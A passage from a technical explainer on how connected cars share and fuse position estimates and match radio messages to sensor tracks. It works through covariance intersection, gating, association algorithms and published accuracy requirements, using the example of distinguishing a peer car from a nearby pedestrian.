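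If each car had been uncertain about its position by 2 m, with unrelated errors, the exchange would have reduced each car's uncertainty to 1.4 m. The distance between them would still be uncertain by only 0.1 m. That distance matters most for recognising Car B, because Car A's sensors also measure it.

### When a car receives its own information back

The update in the example is valid only if Car B's estimate and the incoming one are independent, and they are no longer independent after a single exchange.

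Suppose Car A's position estimate has a standard deviation of 1 m, Car B has no position estimate, and the radio measures the distance between them perfectly. Car B adds this distance to Car A's position and broadcasts the result, which also has a standard deviation of 1 m. If Car A treats the broadcast as independent evidence, it combines two estimates of variance 1 m² and gets 0.5 m². Car A broadcasts its new estimate, and Car B combines 1 m² with 0.5 m² to get 0.33 m². After six messages, which take less than a second at ten messages a second, Car A calculates a standard deviation of 0.28 m. Its real error is still about 1 m, because every message was based on the same original estimate.

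Engineers call this double counting *data incest*. A central computer can prevent it by tracking how closely the errors of each pair of cars are linked, but it needs data from every car, and its workload grows roughly with the cube of the number of cars.

*Covariance intersection* avoids the record-keeping. The cars assume that the link between their errors is unknown and combine estimates in a way that is safe whatever it is. If x₁ and x₂ are the estimates and P₁ and P₂ are their covariance matrices (tables of the uncertainty in each direction), the combined estimate is

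P = [ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹]⁻¹
x = P [ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂]

The software picks the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes P smallest by some measure, often the sum of the variances. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates gives both terms a weight of 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so the same information cannot count twice.

Along a single line, the best ω is always 0 or 1, so the car keeps the more certain estimate. In the exchange of six messages, both cars would have stayed at 1 m. In the depot example, Car B would have taken the 8.0 m position outright, with the same standard deviation of 0.14 m. The method loses very little accuracy when one car's position is much more certain than the other's.

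In two dimensions, covariance intersection can combine two position estimates into one that is better overall than either. Suppose one estimate is accurate to 0.1 m along the lane and 2 m across it, and the other to 2 m along and 0.1 m across. Weighting them equally (ω = 0.5) gives an estimate accurate to 0.14 m in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 0.10 m, but that figure is valid only if the two errors are independent.

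Covariance intersection does not protect against false accuracy values. If Car B reports 0.5 m when its satellite fix is off by 10 m, the combined estimate will be wrong and overconfident. The formula also needs an accuracy value for each position, which some cars, like the Volkswagens tested near Ingolstadt, do not send.

### Simulated fleets and real drones

Tu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Covariance Intersection for Range-based Distributed Cooperative Localization of Multi-Vehicle Systems*, simulated eight vehicles for two minutes, 100 times over. Each had an inertial sensor and a radio that measured distances to the other vehicles five times a second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Four fixed beacons stood at known positions. One vehicle could reach all four, six could reach two, and one could reach none. The team's version of covariance intersection chooses ω so as to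 limit how far the position will drift later, which also keeps errors in heading and speed small. The results for three of the vehicles were:

| Beacons in reach | Error alone | Error with cooperation | Uncertainty the vehicle calculated | Error with a central computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,030 m | 0.17 m | 1.15 m | 0.06 m |
| Two | 9.0 m | 0.13 m | 0.47 m | 0.05 m |
| Four | 0.06 m | 0.06 m | 0.06 m | 0.04 m |

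A vehicle with no beacons could still estimate its position by cooperating with the others. The central computer was more accurate than the distributed method but more vulnerable to data loss. When the team dropped 5% of the data that one vehicle sent to the central computer, that vehicle's position error grew and spread to others whose own links were intact. Vehicles using the distributed method were unaffected.

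A car's calculated uncertainty matters as well as its actual error when another car tries to recognise it. The vehicle without beacons had an error of 0.17 m but a calculated uncertainty of 1.15 m. If Car B broadcast that uncertainty, Car A would have to accept a mismatch of more than a metre, which is enough to include a person walking beside Car B. Guarding against double counting therefore brings back some of the ambiguity that cooperation was meant to remove.

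The simulated distances had no errors from reflections or blocked signals. Real flights give some reassurance, though they used small drones rather than cars. *Decentralized and Fully Onboard* (2026) reports 22 flight experiments in three environments, in which drones measured distances to one another by radio and did all their calculations on board. The drones held formation every time, and their position errors came close to those of a central calculation over the whole flight.

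Cars can also share their lidar point clouds. Software aligns two cars' clouds by searching for the rotation R and shift t that minimise Σ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖², where pᵢ and qᵢ are matching points in the two clouds. This gives the cars' full relative pose, meaning distance, direction and heading. In *Beyond the Vehicle*, Chao, Rasshofer and Knoll (2026) tested this in a driving simulator, at a junction with lidars on its corners and other equipped cars nearby. GPS was off by 8 to 17 m, and the car's own lidar mapping by 0.09 to 0.16 m. Combining that mapping with the shared point clouds reduced the error to 0.016 to 0.028 m in eleven of twelve set-ups.

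In the twelfth, adding scans from other cars to those from four roadside lidars raised the error from 0.019 m to 1.6 m. The cars' scans may have been misaligned themselves. The small errors don't establish absolute accuracy, because the team aligned each estimated path with the true one before measuring the error. This removes any constant offset, so a car that always placed itself 2 m too far north would have shown no error. The results show that shared point clouds can limit drift, but not that Car B's broadcast position would agree with Car A's measurement to 2 cm.

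### Measuring distance by radio

Ultra-wideband radio (UWB) sends very short pulses, which a receiver can time precisely. Car A sends a pulse, Car B replies after a known delay, and Car A computes

distance = c × (round-trip time − reply delay) / 2

where c is the speed of light. The cars don't need synchronised clocks, but their clocks must run at the same rate. If the reply delay is 0.2 milliseconds and the rates differ by 20 parts in a million, the distance is wrong by 0.6 m. One extra message lets the cars cancel most of this error. With a clear line of sight, UWB is accurate to centimetres. Qin and colleagues placed three UWB beacons around the Hong Kong roundabout and found that the measured distances stayed accurate within the beacons' range, on a route where satellite positioning was off by more than 10 m.

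A distance alone puts Car B somewhere on a circle around Car A. In a narrow lane this hardly helps to tell Car B from the person beside it, since if Car B is 8 m straight ahead, a person one metre to its side is 8.06 m from Car A. Car A can calculate the direction from the difference between the distances measured by two antennas on its front bumper. If the antennas are 1.5 m apart and each is accurate to 0.1 m, the sideways error at 8 m is about 0.75 m. *Low-Cost Infrastructure-Free 3D Relative Localization with Sub-Meter Accuracy in Near Field* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports field tests that also achieved accuracy within a metre at short distances, using only UWB sensors on board unmanned vehicles.

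Cellular radios can also measure distance over *sidelink*, the direct connection between two devices that bypasses the base station. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Sidelink Positioning*, simulated it without base stations or roadside equipment and found that accuracy depends mainly on bandwidth. With perfectly synchronised clocks, a one-way timing method was accurate to within 1 m in 32% of cases at 20 MHz, 75% at 40 MHz and 95% at 100 MHz. With imperfect synchronisation, 90% of measurements were accurate to within 6.2 m, 2.5 m and 0.8 m respectively. Two-way timing combined with measured angles was less affected by clock errors. The cellular industry's target for vehicles is 0.5 m in 90% of cases, which Gao and colleagues call challenging without fixed equipment. In simulations of a motorway at 100 MHz, Huawei concluded that sidelink alone would miss an easier target, a relative accuracy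 of 1.5 m, while ZTE concluded that it would meet it. The companies had assumed different antennas and different models of how radio waves spread. For a depot, UWB is the better choice on present evidence, though every car needs the extra radio.

### Which car did Car A measure?

Every update so far has assumed that Car A's lidar measured Car B. If it measured the person instead, cooperation makes the mistake worse.

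Suppose the person is 7 m from Car A, and Car B again predicts its own position as 9.5 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The 2.5 m mismatch is only slightly more than one standard deviation, so a match looks plausible. Car A sends Car B the measurement. Car B gives it a weight of 0.995, which moves its estimate to 7.0 m and reduces its standard deviation to 0.14 m. Car B then broadcasts the position where Car A sees the person. The match looks excellent only because Car A is comparing its measurement with an estimate based almost entirely on that same measurement. Covariance intersection would not prevent this, since it would also adopt the more certain estimate.

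When Car A measures its distance to Car B by radio, the reply carries Car B's identifier, so the distance is already tied to Car B. Car A still has to work out which of the objects its sensors detect is at that distance. *Distributed Relative Localization for Homogeneous Multi-Robot Systems through UWB Ranging* (2026) treats this matching as part of the position estimation. In its indoor experiment, three identical wheeled robots carried ultra-wideband (UWB) radios and lidar, and the software started without information about which robot was which.

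Relative measurements help only after a car has identified which car it measured. Car A should identify Car B using a position for Car B that includes none of Car A's own measurements, and only then exchange updates. To make this possible, each car in a fleet could broadcast two positions, one from its own sensors alone and one improved with data from its neighbours.

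## Matching a message to an object the sensors see

Car A has now predicted Car B's position from a radio message, and its own sensors have produced a track of an approaching object. Engineers use *association* to mean deciding whether a message and a track refer to the same object.

### Putting both positions in one frame

Car A first converts Car B's latitude and longitude into its own frame, so that both positions are distances ahead of Car A and to its side. It subtracts its own position, which leaves a distance ΔE to the east and ΔN to the north, and then rotates the result by its own heading ψ, measured clockwise from north:

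x (ahead) = ΔE sin ψ + ΔN cos ψ
y (to the left) = ΔN sin ψ − ΔE cos ψ

Suppose Car A faces north-east (ψ = 45°) and predicts that Car B is 5.66 m east and 5.66 m north of it. The formulas put Car B at (8.0, 0.0), which is 8 m straight ahead.

An error in Car A's estimate of its own heading shifts every converted position sideways by roughly its distance from Car A times the error in radians. An error of 1° shifts Car B's converted position by 0.14 m at 8 m, 0.87 m at 50 m and 1.75 m at 100 m. This hardly matters in a depot lane, but on a motorway it can put a distant car half a lane from its true position.

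Both positions must also refer to the same point on the car at the same moment. A lidar usually sees only two sides of a car, which form an L that fits four orientations of the car, 90° apart. *A General Framework for Multi-vehicle Cooperative Localization Using Pose Graph* (Shen, Andersen and colleagues, 2017) resolves this ambiguity with the radio data. It uses the broadcast size of the car to work out where the car's reference point would be for each orientation, and favours the orientation that agrees with the car's estimated heading. In the depot example, both positions refer to the middle of Car B's front edge.

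### How far apart is too far

Even if the object is Car B, its predicted and sensed positions will differ a little. Along each axis, the error in Car B's broadcast position has a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and Car A's sensor and own-position errors have a combined standard deviation of 0.3 m. If these errors are independent, their variances add up to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 m², so the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation, sigma, of 0.5 m along each axis.

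Car A's sensors place the object at (7.6, 0.5), which is 0.4 m nearer than predicted and 0.5 m to the left. Car A divides the squared gap by the variance:

d² = (0.4² + 0.5²) / 0.5² = 0.41 / 0.25 = 1.64

The quantity d is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures a gap in units of the expected error. Its general form is d² = (z − p)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − p), where z is the sensed position, p the predicted one and S the covariance matrix of their difference. The matrix matters when the error is larger in one direction than another. At 50 m, a heading uncertainty of 1° raises the sideways sigma from 0.5 m to 1.0 m, while the forward sigma stays at 0.5 m. A one-metre gap then adds 4 to d² if it is forward and 1 if it is sideways.

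Car A next needs a limit g on d², which defines the *gate*, the region in which an object may count as a match. If the object is Car B and the stated errors are accurate, d² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the chance that it exceeds g is e^(−g/2). Setting this chance to 1% gives g = 9.21. With a sigma of 0.5 m, the gate is a circle of radius 1.52 m around the predicted position.

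| Gate | Limit on d² | Radius at sigma 0.5 m | How often it rejects the real Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.99 | 1.22 m | 1 in 20 |
| 99% | 9.21 | 1.52 m | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 13.82 | 1.86 m | 1 in 1,000 |

With a d² of 1.64, the object is well inside the 99% gate. But a person standing at (8.0, 1.5) has a d² of 2.25 / 0.25 = 9.0 and is also inside. The gate accepts the real Car B 99% of the time, but this does not mean that an object inside it is 99% likely to be Car B, because that also depends on what else is in the lane. A 95% gate would exclude this person but still accept one standing 1.2 m from the predicted position.

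### Choosing among the objects inside the gate

When several objects fall inside the gate, each peer can usually match at most one track, and each track at most one peer. If Car A's sensors detect both the car and the person, Car B matches the car, because 1.64 is less than 9.0. The person remains an unrecognised object, and Car A reacts to them as it normally would.

Now suppose a parked van blocks Car A's view of Car B but not of the person. The person's track is the only one inside the gate, so Car A accepts the person as Car B. The software could consider only tracks that its cameras and lidar have classified as cars, but this protects the person only if the classification is right.

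Shen and colleagues allowed for hidden cars by giving each peer a "null observation", which means that the sensors do not see it. The null observation has a fixed mismatch score, and the software leaves the peer unmatched if every real object would score higher. This helps only if the fixed score is low enough. At 9.21, the same as the gate, the software would still match Car B to the person, who scores 9.0. At 5.99, Car A would correctly conclude that it cannot see Car B, but it would also fail to recognise a visible Car B one time in twenty.

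With several peers in view, the best match for one car can spoil the match for another. Suppose Cars B and C stand side by side in neighbouring stalls, facing Car A, with 2.5 m between their centre lines. Car A's estimate of its own position has slipped 1.3 m sideways, so both predictions are 1.3 m away from where the sensors see the cars. Track 1 is really Car B and track 2 is really Car C. The values of d² are:

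| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car B | 6.76 | 57.76 |
| Car C | 5.76 | 6.76 |

A *greedy* method takes the smallest value first. It wrongly matches Car C to track 1, which leaves no track within the gate for Car B. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the pairing with the smallest total. The correct pairing totals 6.76 + 6.76 = 13.52, while the greedy one totals 14.97, which is 5.76 plus 9.21 for leaving Car B unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm therefore identifies both cars correctly. If the slip grows to 1.6 m, the correct pairs score 10.24 each and fall outside the gate, while Car C and track 1 score 3.24. Both methods then mistake Car B for Car C.

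A peer with a poor position estimate can also be matched to the wrong object, because a large sigma lowers its score and the lowest score wins. An object 0.8 m from Car B's predicted position scores 2.56 at a sigma of 0.5 m. If the same object is 3 m from the prediction for another peer, whose sigma is 2 m, it scores only 2.25. Adding the logarithm of the determinant of S to each score corrects this by penalising uncertain predictions. The scores become −0.2 for Car B and 5.0 for the other peer, so the object is matched to Car B.

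### Requiring agreement over time

Car A can also compare the two positions over many messages instead of one. Cantas, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Data Association Between Perception and V2V Communication Sensors*, averaged the Mahalanobis distance over the last n moments:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

If the errors were independent each time, D for the real Car B would settle near 1.25, while D for a person who kept 1.5 m to the side would stay near 3, so the average would soon separate them. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s beside a car moving at 2 m/s leaves the gate even sooner, because they fall 0.6 m behind in one second, which raises their d² from 9.0 to 10.4.

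Position errors usually persist from one message to the next, though. A satellite fix that is 1 m off now will probably be about 1 m off a tenth of a second later, so ten messages in a second may be little better than one. If Car B's broadcast position is 1 m too far towards the person, the person is only 0.5 m from the predicted position, which gives a d of 1 for as long as the error lasts. Someone who keeps pace with Car B then passes any test of position history, and Car A would need other evidence, such as a light signal from Car B.

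*Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (Mu, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter history test. It simulates automated cars that follow a connected car closely and must identify which car is sending the messages. The software compares each sender's satellite position and speed with the radar's measurements, using one chi-square gate for position and another for speed. With a satellite error of 1 m, the position gate has a wide radius of 3 m, but the speed gate allows a difference of only about 0.3 m/s. A car counts as identified after 34 consecutive matches.

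In 100 simulated runs of 20 minutes each, the software never identified the wrong car. It missed about 6% of the connected cars and took 4.5 seconds on average to identify a car. That is acceptable on a motorway, where cars follow one another for minutes, but in the depot the approaching object reaches Car A in four seconds. Car A would have to start matching when Car B was further away, which is impossible if Car B has just come round a corner. The simulation also drew its satellite errors from a normal distribution centred on zero. If it drew a new error at every step, 34 matches in a row were much stronger evidence than they would be on a real road, where errors persist from one step to the next.

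### A road test with two cars

Cantas and colleagues, a team from Ford and Ohio State University, tested association on real cars. Their host car had a forward-looking camera with a 100° field of view and a radio that received the American status messages. Two other cars carried only radios. Software filtered the camera and radio data separately and estimated positions from both at the same instants, ten times a second. It matched tracks greedily by averaged Mahalanobis distance and rejected pairs whose speeds or headings differed too much.

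The team first found that the camera and the radio agreed well enough on position, relative heading and speed for those measurements to be useful. The camera's estimates of length and width differed too much from the dimensions that the cars broadcast. A fleet operator therefore cannot assume that a camera will confirm a peer by its reported size, although a lidar might do better.

In one test, the host car followed the other two around a track where parked cars without radios were also in view. The software matched the first car correctly 100% of the time and the second 98.8%. The second car was often partly hidden behind the first, which made the camera's distance estimates worse, and most of the errors occurred at those times. A confidence score, which fell from 100 to 0 as the reported and sensed positions moved apart, stayed between 90 and 100 for the unobstructed car but ranged from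 45 to 100 for the hidden one.

In the other test, the three cars met at a junction, and every match was correct. While one car passed in front of the other, the camera lost the hidden car and gave it a new identification number when it reappeared. The software had to match it again because its track history had ended with the old number. In a depot lane full of parked vehicles, tracks would often break like this.

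The method worked with ordinary automotive equipment, but only for two connected cars on a test track. An error rate of 1.2% would also be far too high for deciding whether to withhold a warning if those errors involved matching a car's message to a person. The team called for tests with more vehicles in more complex scenes.

### Ghost vehicles in highway simulations

Simulation makes it easier to study larger numbers of vehicles. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) simulated a 5 km highway with four lanes and 60 vehicles per kilometre. Each equipped car broadcast a list of all the vehicles its sensors detected, which is called *cooperative perception*, and the ego vehicle combined these lists with its own tracks. The researchers varied the share of equipped cars from 0 to 100% and gave the senders satellite positioning errors with a standard deviation of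 either 0.5 m or 2 m. They also varied the sensors' accuracy. For an object 50 m away, position measurements had a standard deviation of 5 cm with the good sensors and about 2.5 m with the poor ones.

The study measured *object awareness*, the share of real vehicles that the ego vehicle placed within 5 m of their true position. With good sensors and small satellite positioning errors, awareness within 300 m exceeded 88% when 30% of cars were equipped and 97% when half were. Poor sensors reduced awareness by 10% to 24%, depending on the share of equipped cars, while larger positioning errors reduced it by only about 2%.

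Satellite error mattered much more for *ghost objects*, which are vehicles in the ego vehicle's picture that do not exist or are more than 5 m from the real vehicle they represent. The number of ghosts rose with the satellite error and with the share of equipped cars. Awareness was less affected because most positions with a 2 m error still fall within the 5 m tolerance. A vehicle can count as correctly placed while a duplicate of it appears beside it.

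A companion study, *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve cooperative perception* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2026), kept the share of equipped cars at half and added the sources of error one at a time. With good sensors, the number of vehicles the ego vehicle perceived was close to the true number until the researchers added a satellite positioning error of 2 m, which produced about one extra vehicle in each 50 m band of distance. The traffic density implies about six real vehicles per band. With poor sensors, there were about four extra vehicles per band.

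Some ghosts appeared even when both satellite and sensor errors were small, particularly close to the ego vehicle. They arose because a group of matched tracks may contain only one track from each source, as a sender should not list the same vehicle twice. If a sender reports two vehicles that are close together, the software may attach the sender's report of one to the ego vehicle's track of the other. The correct report then cannot join that group, and if it matches no other group, it remains as an extra vehicle. Both studies used a greedy method based on plain distance, so it is unclear how many of these ghosts would remain with the Hungarian algorithm and a proper use of each track's uncertainty.

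In the depot, a ghost of Car B would make Car A honk or brake unnecessarily. The opposite failure, merging the tracks of two different objects, is more dangerous. It also occurred in the same simulations, although they included only vehicles. If Car A merged a person's track with Car B's message, it would no longer track the person as a separate object.

### Matching the shape of a group

Distance-based matching fails when all the positions are shifted by the same amount, as with the two cars in neighbouring stalls. But such a shift does not change the distances between the cars. If Car A predicts two peers 2.5 m apart and sees two cars 2.5 m apart, the arrangement matches however large the shift is.

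*Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices* (Lei, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes a method based on this idea that needs no satellite positions. Each car lists the objects it detects and the distance between every pair. The software searches the two cars' lists for the largest group of objects with the same arrangement, and uses that group to calculate the cars' relative position. It also compares the message with the ego vehicle's recent past to detect any disagreement between the clocks. If the cars have too few objects in common, it discards the message.

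Newer methods train neural networks to recognise each object by the arrangement of its neighbours. *SparseAlign* (2025) reports that position errors of 1 m and heading errors of 1° reduced detection accuracy by 12% in simulated traffic, compared with about 27% for an earlier method. *Long-SCOPE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its network still matched objects reliably with position errors above 1 m or heading errors above 4°, where the Hungarian algorithm using distance alone paired the wrong objects. A strict confidence threshold for accepting matches worked best with perfect positions, but a looser one worked better with errors because the strict one rejected too many correct matches. The looser threshold suits a system meant to detect as many vehicles as possible, but a system that withholds warnings should use the strict one, even though it will cause some needless honks.

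Other researchers estimate the shift and subtract it. In *CoMET*, Sun, Huang and Cao (2026) studied recordings from real roads in which a roadside lidar sent its detections to a car. Most of the position error was a single shift, common to every object in a message, that drifted slowly. When the car and the roadside unit had at least three objects in common, the two sets of positions differed by more than 1.5 m, which is as wide as the 99% gate in the depot example, about a fifth of the time.

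Their software pairs objects that both sides detect, averages the differences and updates a running estimate of the shift. If the average difference is z, the new estimate is

new shift = old shift + k (z − old shift), with k = p / (p + r²/n)

Here n is the number of pairs, r the error of a single pair (0.6 m) and p the variance of the current estimate. Messages with many pairs therefore change the estimate more than messages with few. When a message has no pairs, as happened 38% of the time, the software keeps the old estimate and increases p. When the software used only the current message, the estimated shift was wrong by more than 1 m in 4% of the messages that had pairs, or 9% when messages arrived 0.4 seconds late. The running estimate was wrong by that much in 2% of messages at either delay. These figures are approximate because the dataset's reference values were capped at about a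 metre.

*CoAnchor* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which one wrong pair distorted the shift estimate and pulled the whole alignment off, and removing the pair visibly improved the alignment. That pair also fitted worst over time, so the CoAnchor method checks each pair against its recent history and gives less weight to those that drift apart. In tests on real-road data with a delay of 0.1 seconds, adding an existing correction method lowered the detection score from 78.8 to 73.2 out of 100, even with no added position error. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and added errors of 0.6 m and 0.6°, CoAnchor scored 67.0, compared with 61.0 for existing methods used one after another.

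Matching by arrangement works only if both cars can see several of the same objects. *V2VLoc* (2025) also notes this limitation. Sun and colleagues can update their running estimate from a single shared object. A depot has many parked cars that both can see, but they stand in evenly spaced rows. With stalls 2.5 m apart, a shift of 1.6 m to one side looks the same as a shift of 0.9 m to the other, except at the ends of the row or beside an empty stall. Sun and colleagues accept a pair only if each object is the other's nearest neighbour, so with two cars in neighbouring stalls, their method would reject both pairs once the shift passed 1.25 m and keep its old estimate instead of adopting a wrong one.

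Ordinary status messages also contain too little information to reveal every position error. Each car reports only its own position. Car A can use several peers' messages to find an error in its own position, because that error shifts all the reported positions equally relative to what its sensors detect. An error in Car B's position affects only Car B's message, so Car A could find it only if Car B also sent a list of the objects around it.

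Such a list would also help with the hidden car. Suppose Car B detects the person beside it and reports itself at (8.0, 0.0) and a person at (8.0, 1.5). Car A sees only the person. Car A's track scores 9.0 as Car B and close to 0 as the reported person, so the software matches it to the person and leaves Car B unmatched. An error in Car B's position would shift both reports together. The method fails if Car B does not detect the person, for instance because they are too close to its side for its sensors to see.

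## How precise the positions must be

In the depot example, the difference between Car B's predicted and sensed positions had a standard deviation, sigma, of 0.5 m on each axis, and a person 1.5 m from Car B fell inside the gate. Whether a sigma of 0.5 m is good enough depends on what the car uses the positions for. It can use them to stay in its lane, to warn of a collision or to tell a peer from whatever is next to it. Engineers have published requirements for the first two uses.

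### Staying in a lane

Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from Ford, derived the requirement from a safety target and the width of the road. They set the target at two fatal crashes per ten billion miles, based on American commercial aviation's record of about 2.5 deaths per ten billion vehicle miles, a rate nearly fifty times lower than on the roads. They assumed that one failure in a hundred kills someone, which allows two failures per hundred million miles. They allotted half of those to the car's mechanical parts and half to the self-driving system, with a tenth of the self-driving system's share for localisation. That leaves one localisation failure in a billion miles, or one in a hundred million hours at 10 mph. This is the *integrity risk*, the probability that a position error exceeds its safe limit without the system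 detecting it.

The largest safe position error is called the *alert limit*, and it depends on road geometry. A 3.6 m freeway lane leaves a 2.1 m wide vehicle 0.75 m on each side, and curvature reduces this to 0.72 m. A heading error of 1.5° swings the ends of the vehicle outwards by another 0.15 m, so the position itself may be wrong by up to 0.57 m. On narrow local streets with tight bends, the limit is only 0.29 m, both sideways and forwards.

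Manufacturers usually quote accuracy as the error that a system stays within 95% of the time, so the alert limit must be converted to the same measure. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations, and all but one in a hundred million lie within 5.73. The freeway limit of 0.57 m therefore requires a standard deviation of at most 0.57 / 5.73 = 0.10 m, or a 95% accuracy of 0.20 m.

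Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the calculation for cars whose drivers supervise the software. They allowed one localisation failure in a million hours, which corresponds to 4.89 standard deviations. To know which freeway lane it is in, a car needs the combined error of its position and its map to stay within 1.57 m. They assigned half of the variance to the map, which leaves 1.57 / √2 = 1.11 m for the car's own positioning error. The required 95% accuracy is therefore 1.96 / 4.89 × 1.11 = 0.44 m.

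| Task | Alert limit | One failure in | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a freeway lane, no driver | 0.57 m | 100 million hours | 0.20 m |
| Keep to a lane on a local street, no driver | 0.29 m | 100 million hours | 0.10 m |
| Identify the freeway lane, driver supervising | 1.11 m | 1 million hours | 0.44 m |
| Identify the lane on a local street, driver supervising | 0.89 m | 1 million hours | 0.36 m |
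| Keep to a freeway lane, driver supervising | 0.41 m | 1 million hours | 0.16 m |
| Keep to a lane on a local street, driver supervising | 0.21 m | 1 million hours | 0.08 m |

The lane-keeping figures are stricter for the supervised car, although it is allowed to fail a hundred times as often. This is because they include an allowance for map errors, which the 2019 figures leave out.

Many of the safety assumptions, such as the share of failures that kill someone, are debatable but hardly affect the result. Allowing ten times as many failures reduces the required margin from 5.73 to 5.32 standard deviations, which relaxes the freeway accuracy requirement only from 0.20 m to 0.21 m. Lane width and the assumption that position errors are Gaussian matter far more.

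### Warning of a collision

A collision warning depends on whether two paths will meet, which usually requires less precision than steering. *System Architecture and Solution Development; High-Accuracy Positioning for C-V2X* (2021), from 5GAA, an association that promotes cellular communication for cars, lists positioning accuracy targets for dozens of uses of vehicle radio. The targets are 1.5 m for warnings at junctions and of emergency braking, 0.5 m for warnings of a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.15 m for automated cars crossing a junction together.

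These targets are set at three standard deviations, so a target of 1.5 m means a standard deviation of 0.5 m. NHTSA's proposed tolerance for V2V radio was also 1.5 m, but at one standard deviation, which allows errors three times as large. Even in 5GAA's own list, 1.5 m is three standard deviations for a junction warning but one for a lane-change warning.

3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, sets targets for positioning by radio. One target in its *Study on scenarios and requirements* (2021) covers two devices within 10 m of each other and moving at up to 30 km/h, as Cars A and B are. Their relative position should be accurate to 0.2 m with 95% confidence, and the service should be available 99% of the time. ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026) specifies a relative sideways accuracy of 0.1 m between vehicles, the same figure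 as in the 2021 study. These are goals for network designers, and existing networks may not meet them.

### Telling Car B from the person beside it

The precision needed for recognition depends on how close other objects are to the peer vehicle. Suppose Car A sees only a person, who is 1.5 m to one side of the middle of Car B's front edge. If Car B is 2 m wide, the person is half a metre from its bodywork.

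Car A calculates d² for the person as it would for any object. With perfect measurements d would be r/σ, where σ is sigma. Random errors make it larger or smaller, so d² follows a *non-central chi-square distribution* with two degrees of freedom and a non-centrality of λ = (r/σ)². The probability that the person falls inside a gate with limit g is

P = Σ [e^(−λ/2) (λ/2)^j / j!] × F(g; 2 + 2j), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

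where F(g; n) is the probability that an ordinary chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom is below g. For Car B itself, r and λ are zero, only the first term remains, and the formula gives 99% for the 99% gate (g = 9.21). For the person 1.5 m away, it gives:

| Sigma | Radius of the 99% gate | Probability that the person falls inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6.07 m | 0.97 |
| 1 m | 3.03 m | 0.90 |
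| 0.5 m | 1.52 m | 0.45 |
| 0.3 m | 0.91 m | 0.018 |
| 0.25 m | 0.76 m | 0.001 |
| 0.2 m | 0.61 m | 0.0000025 |

A less precise position makes a false match more likely because the gate has to grow with the uncertainty. To accept the real Car B 99% of the time, Car A must accept anything within about three standard deviations (sigma) of the predicted position. At a sigma of 2 m, that is a circle 12 m across, which covers the person and most of the lane. The probability of a false match falls steeply as sigma shrinks. Halving sigma from 0.5 m to 0.25 m cuts it by a factor of about 430.

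Only the ratio r/σ matters, so the table also works for other distances. Reducing the probability to one in a million takes a ratio of about 7.7, so σ must be about 0.2 m for a person 1.5 m away and 0.13 m for a person 1 m away. For someone crossing half a metre in front of Car B's bumper, σ would have to be 0.065 m. That is hard to achieve between two moving cars, so Car A could not rely on position alone to tell that person from Car B.

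Sigma includes the errors of both cars. If Car B's reported position and Car A's measurements contribute equally, each can have a standard deviation of up to 0.14 m, which is a 95% accuracy of 0.28 m. Ignoring the error of Car A's sensors, two cars that meet the 2019 requirement for local streets would do much better. Two cars that only meet the freeway requirement would have a combined sigma of 0.14 m sideways but 0.35 m forwards, because that requirement allows a larger error along the road. Car A could then distinguish Car B from a person beside it, but not reliably from a person 1.5 m in front of it.

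The position accuracy targets for collision warnings are too loose to reliably tell a person from Car B. If NHTSA's 1.5 m is taken as the standard deviation on each axis, the person would fall inside the gate at least 96% of the time. If both cars met 5GAA's target for junction warnings, the person would fall inside it 76% of the time. The 5GAA target closest to the depot case, for "joint authentication and proof of localisation" in automated valet parking, is 1 m at three standard deviations. With that target, Car A would still mistake about one person in 18 for Car B, even if its own measurements were perfect.

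An engineer who cannot reduce sigma can narrow the gate instead, but Car A will then reject the real Car B more often. With sigma at 0.5 m, the trade-off is:

| Real Car B rejected | Person 1.5 m away accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 1.8% |

Car A would have to honk at half of its peers to match the error rate that a sigma of 0.3 m gives with the full gate. However small the gate, Car B is at most e^(r²/2σ²) times as likely to pass as the person, which is 90 times in this case. To reduce false matches to 2.5 in a million, Car A would have to shrink the gate until it recognised the real Car B only about once in 4,400 attempts. Better positions therefore help much more than a stricter test.

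### When errors do not follow the bell curve

The smallest probabilities in these tables depend on very rare errors, for which the Gaussian distribution is least reliable. Reid and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 study that real localisation errors may not be Gaussian. In the Hong Kong tests, a method accurate to centimetres under open sky was off by 15 m.

A small share of bad positions can cause most of the risk. Suppose sigma is 0.2 m for 99% of the time and 2 m for the remaining 1%, perhaps because a satellite signal has bounced off a wall. Car A does not detect the bad spells, so it keeps the gate at 0.61 m. During a bad spell, the person falls inside the gate about 3.4% of the time. The overall rate is therefore about 340 in a million, nearly 140 times the Gaussian figure. Halving both the ordinary sigma and the gate would only cut the risk to about a quarter, so the engineer would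 then gain more by detecting the bad spells.

Position errors persist over time, so the 1% of an hour when positions are bad could be a single stretch of 36 seconds. Averaging the messages from the four seconds in which the object approaches Car A would not reveal it.

### Integrity monitoring and protection levels

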